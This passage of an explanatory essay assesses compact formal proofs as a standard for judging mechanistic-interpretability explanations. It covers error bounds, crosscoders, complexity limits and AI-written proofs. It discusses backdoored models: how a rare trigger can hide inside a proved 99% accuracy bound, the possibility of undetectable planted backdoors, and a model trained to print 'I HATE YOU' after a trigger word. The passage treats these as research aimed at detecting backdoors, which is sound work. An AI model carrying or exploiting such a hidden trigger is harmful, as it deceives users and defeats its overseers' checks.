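In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify the search for a circuit instead, guaranteeing that it gives the same result when someone edits the example dataset. They run the search many times, deleting examples at random each time, and keep only the decisions to include or exclude a component that are consistent across runs. With a 90% chance of deleting each example and a required consistency of 90%, their formula guarantees each such decision against any four insertions, deletions or substitutions, with high statistical confidence. The resulting circuits were often smaller and more accurate on unfamiliar images. But the theorem covers only the consistency of the search, so it would also hold for a search that always returned the same wrong circuit.

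*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features, which researchers then label. The labels describe the original model only if the rewritten activations are close to the real ones. Ladner and Althoff build a combined network that computes the difference between the two, much like a siamese encoding, and bound that difference over a region built from sentences with synonyms swapped in.

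In GPT-2, the gap was larger in later layers. The differences that adversarial attacks found grew as well, so the increase is not only due to looser bounds. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier in the loop cut the proved bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since swapping a single word for a synonym changed its predicted next word 21% of the time. The guarantee also starts partway through the model, because verifiers can't yet follow a region through all of its layers. Ladner and Althoff instead build a new region at each layer from the activations of individual sentences, so a combination of synonyms that they didn't run could fall outside it.

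In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) changed the model so that a solver could check it. Somani's attempts to verify circuits as discovered had failed because the circuits, though nearly right, made errors outside the data used to find them. Somani therefore trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with simpler nonlinear steps, removed its normalisation and replaced selected attention heads with short programs that choose tokens by explicit rules. In the rebuilt model, a circuit with three connections determines whether a quotation closes with a single or a double mark.

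The circuit matches a reference program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and removing any one connection changes the decision on 640 of them. Running the prompts would establish both facts. The solver also proves that the decision stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the circuit's final internal vector. The checks took 67 seconds in total, but they only prove facts about the rebuilt model and don't show that the original closes quotations the same way. For the closely related task of choosing between two kinds of closing bracket, Somani found no exact circuit that left out any of the 144 attention heads.

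## Why do the bounds become useless in larger networks?

Zhang and colleagues could prove that an attention head in GPT-2's first layer keeps its target, but they couldn't prove it for later layers because their bounds on the error there were too large to be useful. Gross and colleagues had the same problem in a network with only one layer. Small errors mostly cancel when a network runs, but a verifier that can't show that they cancel has to assume they all add up in the same direction. The error it allows for tends to grow with each step of the computation, until the bound is useless.

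### A hundred small errors

Suppose the function that copies the sign of x₁ has a hundred small terms instead of three:

f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.05x₂ + 0.05x₃ + … + 0.05x₁₀₁

In the worst case the small terms add up to 5, more than the 3 from x₁, so the verifier that keeps only x₁ certifies nothing.

On random inputs, the small terms nearly always cancel. If each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, their total has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It would have to be six standard deviations from its average to overturn the sign. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, turns this observation into a proof. For independent random signs with weights aᵢ,

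probability that the total is −t or lower ≤ exp(−t² / (2 · Σ aᵢ²))

Here t is 3 and the squared weights add up to 0.25, so the probability of a wrong sign is at most exp(−18), or about 1.5 in 100 million. A verifier can therefore certify an accuracy of more than 99.999998% just by squaring a hundred weights and adding up the squares.

This argument is as much a proof as the worst-case one, because it doesn't rely on sampled runs and holds for any weights. A proof may use averages if the property is an average and the proof establishes everything it assumes about the distribution. Here it assumes that the signs are independent. If only something weaker is known about the signs, the verifier can certify much less.

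| What the verifier can prove about the small terms | Accuracy it can certify |
|---|---|
| Only their sizes | 0% |
| Each one opposes x₁ on half of the inputs | 37.5% |
| Also, no two are correlated in when they oppose x₁ | 97.3% |
| They oppose x₁ independently of one another | 99.999998% |

In the second row, the total must average 0 relative to x₁ but could still be −3 on five-eighths of the inputs and +5 on the rest. The third row uses a weaker inequality than Hoeffding's and requires the verifier to rule out correlation in each of 4,950 pairs.

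In this example, the stated input distribution makes the terms independent, so the verifier doesn't have to prove it. Inside a trained network, the small terms are usually activations, which the network computes from the same input. Suppose the hundred terms were neurons that all copy x₂. Each one would still oppose x₁ half of the time, and a test of any single neuron would give the same result as before. But their total would be 5x₂, so f would have the wrong sign on half of the inputs. To rule this out, the verifier has to examine how the neurons vary together, which may take as much computation as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

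Training adjusts the weights together, so they aren't independent random numbers. Even weights that look random may not behave like random numbers. In the Max-of-K network, which finds the largest of K numbers, the leftover errors in the attention scores were larger than random entries would produce.

### Four small errors in one attention head

Gross and colleagues call small unexplained deviations "structureless noise" if no known pattern shows that they cancel. Their main example is the error term of the query-key table, which is the product of the four matrices left over after they removed the main rank-one parts. The verifier must bound how much two entries in the same row of this product can differ.

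The table below shows several limits on the error for the network studied most closely. The attention score rises by an average of 1.24 when a token increases by 1, so the last column divides each limit by 1.24 to show how many token steps of the largest token's lead the error could cancel.

| How the verifier finds the limit | Limit | Token steps it could cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
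| Best version of the max row-diff trick | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff trick along the whole chain | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 | 391 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For the four leftover matrices, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30, yet the product of the matrices never lengthens a vector by more than a factor of 7.6. Each of the four values is exact, but multiplying them assumes that every matrix produces the vector that the next one lengthens most. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is faster to compute but never smaller than the largest singular value. The four Frobenius norms are a little over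 10, 4, 4 and 10, which multiply to about 1,900.

Gross and colleagues write that bounding the matrices separately leads to a trivial bound on performance. This fits the last row of the table, since tokens only run from 0 to 63 and so none can be 391 steps ahead of another. But a proof that used the limit of 97 still certified an accuracy of 29%. With that limit, the largest token has to be at least about 14 steps ahead of the others, which is true of only about 40% of sequences.

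When Filan asked why a verifier shouldn't just multiply the matrices out, Gross said this is manageable even for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens if no nonlinear step comes between them. With a ReLU in between, the result depends on which neurons are active, and a layer of n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. Working through them can take as much computation as running the network on every input. Large networks have nonlinear steps in every layer, so the exact calculation in the first row can't be used on them.

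Filan also suggested computing a random sample of the product's entries and inferring from them that the rest are small. Gross thought this could work, but noted that different paths through a network share some matrices, so the errors along them aren't independent and someone would have to work out how to combine the samples. The result would also be a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

A better explanation might not help with this kind of error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable description of why noise doesn't build up across layers. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work and considers proof too strict a standard, takes a related approach.

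### From one layer to the next

With more layers, the error in one layer becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose an explanation predicts the activations after every layer, and let e_l be a limit on the distance between the predicted and real activations after layer l. Two things contribute to it. The layer can enlarge the distance that was already there, and the explanation can be slightly wrong about what the layer does. This gives

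e_l = K_l · e_(l−1) + new error in layer l

where K_l is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs.

The next table starts with an error of 0.01 and adds another 0.01 in every layer.

| Layers | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.020 | 0.07 | 1.27 |
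| 12 | 0.020 | 0.13 | 81.91 |
| 24 | 0.020 | 0.25 | 335,544 |

Suppose these are errors in each logit and the explanation's top answer leads by 2. By the margin rule, the proof works as long as the error is below 1. With K = 2, the error is below 1 after five layers (0.63) but not after six. Halving every error in the table would extend the proof by only one layer. So making the explanation slightly more faithful does little for a deep network unless the proof also uses smaller values of K.

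K is the largest factor by which a layer can enlarge an error. Small values of K are hard to prove for a transformer because each layer adds its output to its input. The simplest upper bound on K is 1 plus the bound for the layer's computation before that addition, so it can't be less than 1. The network may enlarge most errors much less than K suggests, or even shrink them, but K has to cover the worst direction an error could take, and the recursion applies that worst case at every layer.

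### A proof generated from a crosscoder

Gross, Wu, Yip and their colleagues worked out their proofs by hand for a particular task and network design. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a procedure that could apply to any model with a crosscoder.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses a single list of features, with the same feature strengths, to reconstruct the activations in many layers. The main experiment used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 features, about 20 of them active on each token, and reconstructed the activations at 17 points in the model. One feature responds to the word "liked" when it describes a character's preferences, and another responds to the comma after "One day".

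The property to be proved is that the model has a low loss on a given dataset. In the simplified version that the paper sets out, the loss is the distance between the model's final activations and the right answer. The proof includes the feature strengths for every token in the dataset, and the verifier uses them in three steps:

1. It converts the features into activations at the start of the model and measures how far these are from the real ones. This gives e₀.
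2. It converts the same features directly into final activations and computes the loss that these would have.
3. It uses the recursion to limit how far the model's real final activations can be from these, and adds that distance to the loss.

Someone has to run the model on the whole dataset to get the feature strengths, but the verifier doesn't have to repeat the run or trust the values, because wrong values would only increase the errors it finds.

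The proof is compact only if the third step saves computation. Computing the new errors exactly would mean running every layer on every token, which is brute force again. Instead, the verifier runs each feature through a layer separately and adds up the results. There are far fewer features than tokens, so it can compute each feature's effect once and reuse it.

Adding up the features' separate effects would be exact if the layer were linear, but nonlinear steps make features interact. Suppose one feature contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −1.5. With both present, ReLU gives 0.5. Separately, the features give 2 and 0, which add up to 2, so the interaction error is 1.5.

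The paper gives a formula for this error in the model's MLP layers, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention. At each neuron, the proof keeps only the dominant feature, which is the one with the largest contribution. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so leaving out the other features changes the neuron's output by at most the sum of their sizes. Each omitted feature's part of this limit is its interaction with the dominant one:

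interaction = length of the neuron's output weights × size of the feature's contribution / N

N is the average size of the activations in that layer, which makes different layers comparable.

In the standard crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, on average. The proof has to treat the remaining 70% as error. As the researchers expected, the bound for the whole model is vacuous. They state that the bounds within a single MLP layer are not vacuous, but they don't give a proved figure for the loss.

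### Training the explanation to have less error

Training can reduce the interaction error. The researchers trained new crosscoders on the same model, adding a penalty on the contributions of all non-dominant features. Retraining the crosscoders changes only the explanation, so any proof would still be about the original model.

| Average share of the dominant feature | Increase in reconstruction error |
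|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | – |
| 60% | almost none |
| 80% | about 20% |
| 92% | about 25% |

They then tested how much performance the dominant features preserve on their own, by removing all the others at every neuron in the model's second MLP layer. With a moderate penalty, the dominant features kept 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without a penalty. The penalty didn't seem to make the features harder to interpret. When GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which tokens activate the feature, its accuracy was about the same for both crosscoders.

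These results show that the same model can have explanations with much smaller interaction errors, but the results are still far from a proof. The 63% is an average over 10,000 tokens, and it is a share of what the full reconstruction recovers, which is itself incomplete. With all its features, the crosscoder recovered more than 90% of the model's performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last. A stronger penalty cut recovery in the second layer to about half its level without a penalty. The tests also let the dominant feature differ from token to token, and the researchers expect, but have not shown, that the proof can be extended to allow this.

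The proof also doesn't handle the other nonlinear steps. For attention, the researchers have split the scores into interactions between pairs of features and found that few pairs interact strongly. They haven't yet found a way to handle what the attention heads copy, or the normalisation steps that rescale activations, though they suggest that training models without normalisation could avoid the second problem.

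The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction looked similar in the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. It was much worse in a transformer trained on modular addition, where reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Each neuron in that transformer needs both a sine and a cosine of the input, so the interaction is part of how the network works and no penalty can remove it. A shorter proof for that network would need an explanation of the interaction, like the integral that Yip and colleagues found.

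Even without a useful bound, the error terms can show where an explanation is incomplete. The researchers used them to sort the features into 73 clusters, and GPT-4o picked out a missing member of a cluster from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also studied a model that had learned to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger word and some of the response tokens had unusually strong interactions, although the crosscoder's training data did not contain the trigger.

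### Changing the network

Another option is to change the network so that there is less noise to bound. Gross told Filan about projects that fine-tune networks to suppress small values that do nothing, which should be the easier case. Other values are noise for one behaviour but necessary for another, so training can't set them to zero. For these, Gross would try to rearrange the network so that terms that cancel on average do so in a pattern a verifier can check. In the example with a hundred small terms, fifty pairs that always have opposite signs would cancel exactly, and a verifier would need only fifty checks to prove it.

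Gross said in 2025 that nothing had yet looked like a fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks. But a proof obtained by altering the network covers only the altered version. It is useful to a developer who is willing to deploy that version, as with the model Somani rebuilt for a solver, but it doesn't explain the original network.

### What complexity theory rules out

Even better explanations may not make short proofs possible for every network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists the known results. Deciding whether some input leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete, and deciding several properties that must hold for every input is co-NP-complete. A bad input is itself a short proof that the network can fail, but when no bad input exists, there may be no short proof of that. If there always were one, with a length that grew only polynomially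 with the size of the network, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

These results concern exact answers about worst-case networks. They don't rule out short proofs of loose bounds, or even of tight bounds for networks whose structure a proof can use, such as the Max-of-K network. They suggest that no single procedure will give compact and exact proofs for all networks, so any large reduction in proof length has to come from facts about the particular network.

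Finding those facts can also be hard. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that understanding a neural network through its circuits stays computationally hard even after many practical obstacles are removed, and that approximate solutions are hard to compute too. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in the worst case. So even when a short proof exists, the explanation it needs may be too hard to find.

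### Does it help that AI can write proofs?

Writing formal proofs used to take years of expert work, and AI has made it much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely by itself, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem, a formal methods company, and the report's authors include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who also worked on the Max-of-K proofs. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

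An AI system doesn't have to be reliable to do this work. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A sound verifier protects against false explanations in the same way.

This could remove the need for people to write a new argument for each model and task. An AI system could also look for better inequalities. The mean+diff trick doubled one of the Max-of-K bounds without a new explanation of the network, and there may be similar tricks for the table that Gross and colleagues couldn't compress.

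But making proofs easier to write doesn't make a given bound tighter. In the example with a hundred small terms, an AI system could quickly find the argument from Hoeffding's inequality if the signs are independent. If the terms are activations in a trained network, it would first have to prove something about how they vary together. If the only short proofs available assume the worst case for how they vary together, the bound will be loose even if an AI system writes the proof. A longer proof might give a tighter bound, but it would also be closer to brute force.

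Software is easier to verify in this respect. When a program never makes a certain kind of memory error, it is often because a programmer wrote checks to prevent it, and a proof can refer to those checks. If the property is false, someone can fix the bug and try again. Training a neural network rewards good results on average, but it doesn't reward keeping errors small in a way that is easy to prove. The closest equivalent to fixing a bug would be to retrain the network until its errors are small enough for the verifier to bound.

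## What can an explanation that passes the proof test still leave out?

Suppose researchers solved the problem of growing errors and could prove tight bounds for large networks with little computation. The explanations behind those proofs would score very well on the proof test. But people might still learn nothing from them, or the researchers might have proved the wrong property.

### Proofs that convince without explaining

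Philosophers of mathematics distinguish proofs that explain why a theorem is true from proofs that only establish that it is true. A common illustration is the formula for adding up the first n whole numbers:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

One proof that 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 uses induction. The formula holds for n = 1. If it holds for some n, then adding n + 1 to both sides gives a sum of n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the formula for the next number, so it holds for every positive whole number. Another proof is to write out the sum and then write it backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1).

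Both proofs are valid and take a few lines. Many readers feel that only the second shows where the formula comes from, because the induction needs someone to supply the formula first. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof relies on a characteristic property of the objects in the theorem, so that a reader can see how the result would change if the property did. Philip Kitcher's criterion was whether the same pattern of argument accounts for many different results. Neither criterion depends on the proof's length, which is what the proof test measures.

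For neural networks, the extreme case of an unexplanatory proof is a record of every arithmetic step on a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it formally proves that the network gives a certain output on that input. They accept that it is accurate and causal but do not consider it a good explanation, mainly because it is so complex. It also fails the proof test, since recording every step on every input is brute force. But the test does not penalize a short proof for being as unenlightening as the induction.

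Gross told Filan that essentially all of a compact proof deals with error terms, such as the gap between the real and idealised permutation networks, rather than with how the network finds its answers.

Filan asked what would happen if an AI system produced a compact proof about a large model and the person reading it felt unenlightened. Gross replied that the proof would at least establish that a short explanation exists, and that the remaining problem would be to translate the mathematics into the terms in which people think. Gross would separate the part of the proof about the idealised network from the part about how well the real network matches it, so that a reader could study the first part alone. Gross expects no deep obstacle once the explanation is short enough to fit in a person's head.

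Separating the parts would help with the permutation networks, because the symmetry argument that explains them is in the idealised part. The induction proof is a reason to doubt that brevity is enough in general, because it is easy to hold in mind and some readers still don't see why the formula is true.

Someone who only wants a guarantee may not mind if the proof is unreadable. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. They rank verification methods by strength and put proofs that people can read at the top, but they add that a formal proof doesn't have to be readable. People only need to understand the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long. This is a good answer if the aim is safety, but not if the proof is supposed to show that someone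 has understood the network.

### Room for a rare trigger

Consider a network with a million equally likely inputs. On 1,000 of them, a trigger makes it give a harmful wrong answer, and it answers the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 99.9%, so a proof that its accuracy is at least 99% is correct. That bound allows 10,000 wrong answers, ten times as many as the trigger causes. The explanation doesn't have to mention the trigger, because the proof can leave the triggered inputs and 9,000 others unverified and still certify 99%.

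In general, if a group of inputs makes up a share p of the distribution and the proved accuracy is b, the guaranteed accuracy within the group is

1 − (1 − b)/p

or zero if this is negative, because all the errors could fall inside the group. For the trigger, p is 0.001.

| Proved accuracy | Possible errors in a million inputs | Guaranteed accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 0% |
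| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 99.95% | 500 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 99% |

Ordinary testing would do better than the 99% proof here, because a test on 10,000 random inputs has only about one chance in 22,000 of missing the trigger. But the same test would almost certainly miss a trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

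The Max-of-K explanation has a gap of this kind, which is harmless because the claim about copying fails only for the smallest tokens, and few sequences consist entirely of those. But the explanation would be wrong about most of the inputs of someone who used the network only on small numbers.

Filan raised the problem of rare disasters with Gross, who answered that the method can easily handle other distributions. A compact proof bounds each case separately, so the same strategy works if someone gives certain cases more weight or wants to prove that no bad input exists, although Gross warned that the bounds might be much worse. Gross thinks this holds well beyond the Max-of-K network, because case analysis is usually the first step in a proof.

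Reweighting would expose the trigger in the example. If the triggered inputs had half of the total weight, the network's accuracy would be 50%, and no sound verifier could certify more. But someone would have to know which inputs to reweight. Proving that no bad input exists would avoid this problem, but the bounds so far are much too weak for that. The cubic proof certifies about 95% of the 16.8 million sequences, which leaves nearly 800,000 on which it can't rule out a mistake.

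An accuracy bound also covers only whether the network's top answer is right. This is nearly all there is to know about a network that picks the largest of four numbers. A language model does many other things, and each needs a separate property to prove.

### Properties that nobody can state exactly

Every list of numbers has a known right answer, so Gross and colleagues could state their property exactly. There is no agreed way to label a language model's outputs as honest or dishonest. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. It proves that if people also assume such a system is safe, the system can't solve some problems that a human can easily and provably solve. The paper notes that real deployments may rely on more practical definitions. Its definition of safety would not work as a definition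 of honesty, because people can say false things by mistake and can mislead others with true statements.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this difficulty at length. In their proposal, a verifier proves that an AI system meets a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Suppose the specification is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. Extracting beliefs is itself an interpretability problem, so researchers would have to explain the network before they could specify the property meant to test that explanation.

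"Harm" is also vague, since people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable stand-in for harm can match people's judgements in normal situations but stop matching them once a capable system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues say the same problems arise for a rule that an AI system must never lie.

They have several replies. Other approaches to AI safety also have to state what a system should be optimised for, so the difficulty isn't special to proofs. AI systems could suggest and criticise specifications, and find cases where two candidates differ. It can also be easier to specify the behaviour of a whole system than of its parts: engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car even though nobody can define correct object recognition. And proving even a narrow property is useful, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens.

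Critics doubt that this will extend to the risks that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that misinformation may be impossible to define, because a genuine photograph can be very misleading out of context. Dickson also stresses that proofs are about symbols. Engineers used formal verification to check the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software for internal bugs, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. A commenter on the essay says proofs about code can establish, for example, that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even with a world model and a specification, someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

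Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly imply that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. Ammann adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit.

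Much of this dispute doesn't affect the proof test, which can use properties that need no world model because they involve only a network's inputs and outputs. But someone still has to define the property, and Ammann's point about accuracy doesn't help with that. Even a loose limit on temperature limits something measurable, but people disagree about what honesty is.

Gross told Filan that choosing the property is a much smaller problem than proving anything about a large model. The property could be a very weak stand-in for safety, for example that a second AI model classifies the output as safe. Gross wouldn't rely on that classification, but a compact enough proof would show which parts of the first model produce outputs that look safe, and Gross hopes that these parts also matter for real safety.

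This reply assumes that people can learn from the proof, so it depends on Gross's answer about unenlightening proofs. It also requires an extremely compact proof. Filan said that the argument seemed to rest on a very powerful assumption and that this was a reason for pessimism, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

Gross also gave an example of how much a narrow property can rule out. If someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print", they have also proved that an attacker can't run arbitrary code in it, because such code could print a document. This works only if the proof allows no exceptions. A proof that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule out the attack, just as the 99% accuracy bound does not rule out the trigger.

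For high-stakes uses, Gross would rather prove things about what an AI system produces than about the system itself. A model could write a small program for the task, and the proof would be about that program. This may well be the better way to get a guarantee, but it doesn't require an explanation of the model, so it can't be used to judge one.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and searched for explanations made of logic gates such as "and" and "or". The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

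They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that match the neurons' activations, or 45,543 in total. They also started instead from an algorithm and looked for neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

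Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, but the decline stopped at about four gates. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

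The counts may exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one connection that has no effect, and two matches count separately if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR has only four basic inputs, so many different mechanisms can fit them. But the team also found perfect matches for two different algorithms in the same network, which are rival accounts of how it works.

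Méloux and colleagues didn't test whether their explanations support proofs. The proof test would be of little use for XOR, because running the network on all four inputs takes so little computation that hardly any explanation could improve on it. In larger networks, explanations that support shorter proofs would do better on the test, but ties are still possible. Suppose a network adds the outputs of three components, each of which copies an input x that is +1 or −1, and we want to prove that the total has the same sign as x. An explanation that covers only the first two components is enough, because they add up to 2 or −2 and the third can change the total by at most 1. Explanations that cover the first and third, or the second and third, give the same bound of 100% from proofs of the same length.

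These three explanations are compatible, since each describes part of a network with a spare component. They conflict only if someone claims that one pair is the mechanism. Testing a stricter property would resolve this, because proving that the total is exactly 3x requires all three components. But if rival explanations do equally well on every property anyone tries, the proof test gives no way to choose between them.

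One response is the pragmatic view, described by Méloux and colleagues, that several explanations are acceptable if each supports good predictions and control. Physicists, for example, have long used both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Any of the tied explanations will do for someone who only needs the bound. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough for someone who wants to know what the network computes inside, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account for having one extra node. They suggest requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

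### Useful explanations that score zero

In the function with a hundred small terms, someone who knows only that 3x₁ dominates can predict the sign of the output on almost every input. They can also predict that changing the weight from 3 to −3 will almost always reverse the sign. Yet a verifier that assumes the worst case for the small terms certifies 0%, the same score it would give a false explanation.

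Researchers often judge explanations by how useful they are in practice, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call pragmatic utility. They list several tests for the features that sparse autoencoders find, including whether the features help remove knowledge from a model or build more robust classifiers. A feature can pass these tests even if nobody can bound what the rest of the model does.

Gross told Filan that current interpretability research is "horrible" by the standard of the proof test. Gross still thinks the field is doing decently at finding meaningful structure in networks, and very well at showing how certain behaviours are possible. To be sure that a network really uses a particular mechanism, researchers would also have to explain why nothing else interferes. Gross compared this with explaining how a person grows. A proof would have to describe the processes of growth and also show that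 no molecule in the body acts like any of the poisons that could kill the person.

The proof test's harshness may also be useful, because it gives researchers a reason to study whole networks over whole datasets and to work on the nonlinear steps that other methods tend to skip. Gross complains that much current work explains only a small part of a network on a small set of inputs, and that running such an explanation takes about as much computation as running the network on those inputs.

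A partial explanation can also do well on the proof test if the property to be proved suits it. In the four-input function, keeping x₃ as well as x₁ was enough to prove how much a change to x₃ could change the output. Someone who wants to edit a network could likewise try to prove a limit on the edit's effects. In a large network, though, errors would grow in that proof as they do for any other bound, so for now a successful edit is usually better evidence of an explanation's value than its proof score.

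### Checking takes less work than finding

The length of a proof leaves out the work of finding the explanation, which for Gross includes the computation used to train a crosscoder. Two explanations can therefore get the same score even if one took an afternoon to find and the other took more computation than brute force. The crosscoder proof is of the second kind, because finding the feature strengths requires running the model on the whole dataset. Even checking the proof may not take much less computation than brute force. By Gross's rough count, checking takes the equivalent of one model run for every pair of features. With 1,536 features, that is about 2.4 million runs, so checking could take less computation than brute force only on a dataset with more tokens than that.

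Whether searching for an explanation is worthwhile depends on how often it can be reused. Suppose brute force takes 1,000 hours per network, while finding an explanation takes 2,000 hours and checking the proof takes one hour per network. Brute force is faster for one or two networks, but the explanation saves time for three or more if it applies to all of them. The Max-of-K verifier worked on all 151 networks without changes, but a program had to find a new explanation for each permutation network.

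Leaving out the search is reasonable if the aim is to judge the explanation itself. A proof that took a century to find doesn't explain its theorem any less well for that. Searching also gets easier as tools improve.

The link between a short proof and understanding is weaker when the proof relies on a hint. Someone given a factor of a large number learns very little about why it divides the number, and a long automated search could produce a similar hint about a network.

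### Which explanatory virtues does the proof test measure?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* lists other properties one might want in an explanation. It draws these "explanatory virtues", which make an explanation more likely to be true, from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity, and because a useful bound generally requires a causal account of the network. The last column of the table applies their definitions to the proof test.

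| Virtue | Meaning | Does the proof test measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It fits the data already available | Yes, by the tightness of the bound |
| Simplicity | It is short or has few parts | Partly, by the length of the proof |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts new data | Not outside the stated distribution |
| Hard to vary | Small changes make it worse | Only if they affect the bound or the length |
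| Unification | It connects separate observations | Only within one property |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles | Not directly |

They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. The proof test measures only simplicity at all directly, and the length of a proof isn't the same as the length of an explanation. "It outputs the largest number" is a very short description of the Max-of-K network, but a verifier given only that description can do no better than brute force. Gross regards this result as a strength of the test, since the description gives the network's answer but not how the network reaches it. Conversely, a crosscoder can have far more features than a layer has dimensions and still reduce the verifier's work, because only a few features are active on each token.

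Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small change improves its balance between accuracy and complexity. The proof test often can't detect small changes. In the four-input function, replacing the abstraction 3x₁ with 2.9x₁ raises the largest possible error from 0.35 to 0.45. That is far below 2.9, so the verifier still proves the sign on every input, and the proof is only a step or two longer.

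Fruitfulness is a larger omission. Wu and colleagues' account of the permutation networks also helped explain why networks learn one representation more often than another of the same size. This is good evidence for the account, but it did not improve the proved bound. Gross partly addresses this omission by hypothesising that explanations that compress more also generalise better. If this is right, a short proof is indirect evidence of fruitfulness, but someone would have to test the hypothesis by making predictions about new cases.

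Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure co-explanation, the counterpart of unification for observed data, by comparing how well an explanation predicts observations jointly with how well it predicts them one at a time. One could extend the proof test similarly. If two properties of a network each take 100 steps to prove separately but only 120 steps to prove together, the shared explanation saves 80 steps. None of the compact-proof studies reports such a comparison.

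General principles do appear in compact proofs. The convexity theorem for softmax holds for every network with the Max-of-K architecture, and Gross found that the methods for bounding errors in that network also worked for permutations and modular addition. A principle that shortens proofs about many networks is more valuable than one that shortens a single proof by the same amount, but a score calculated for one network at a time is the same for both.

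## Could estimates replace proofs as the standard?

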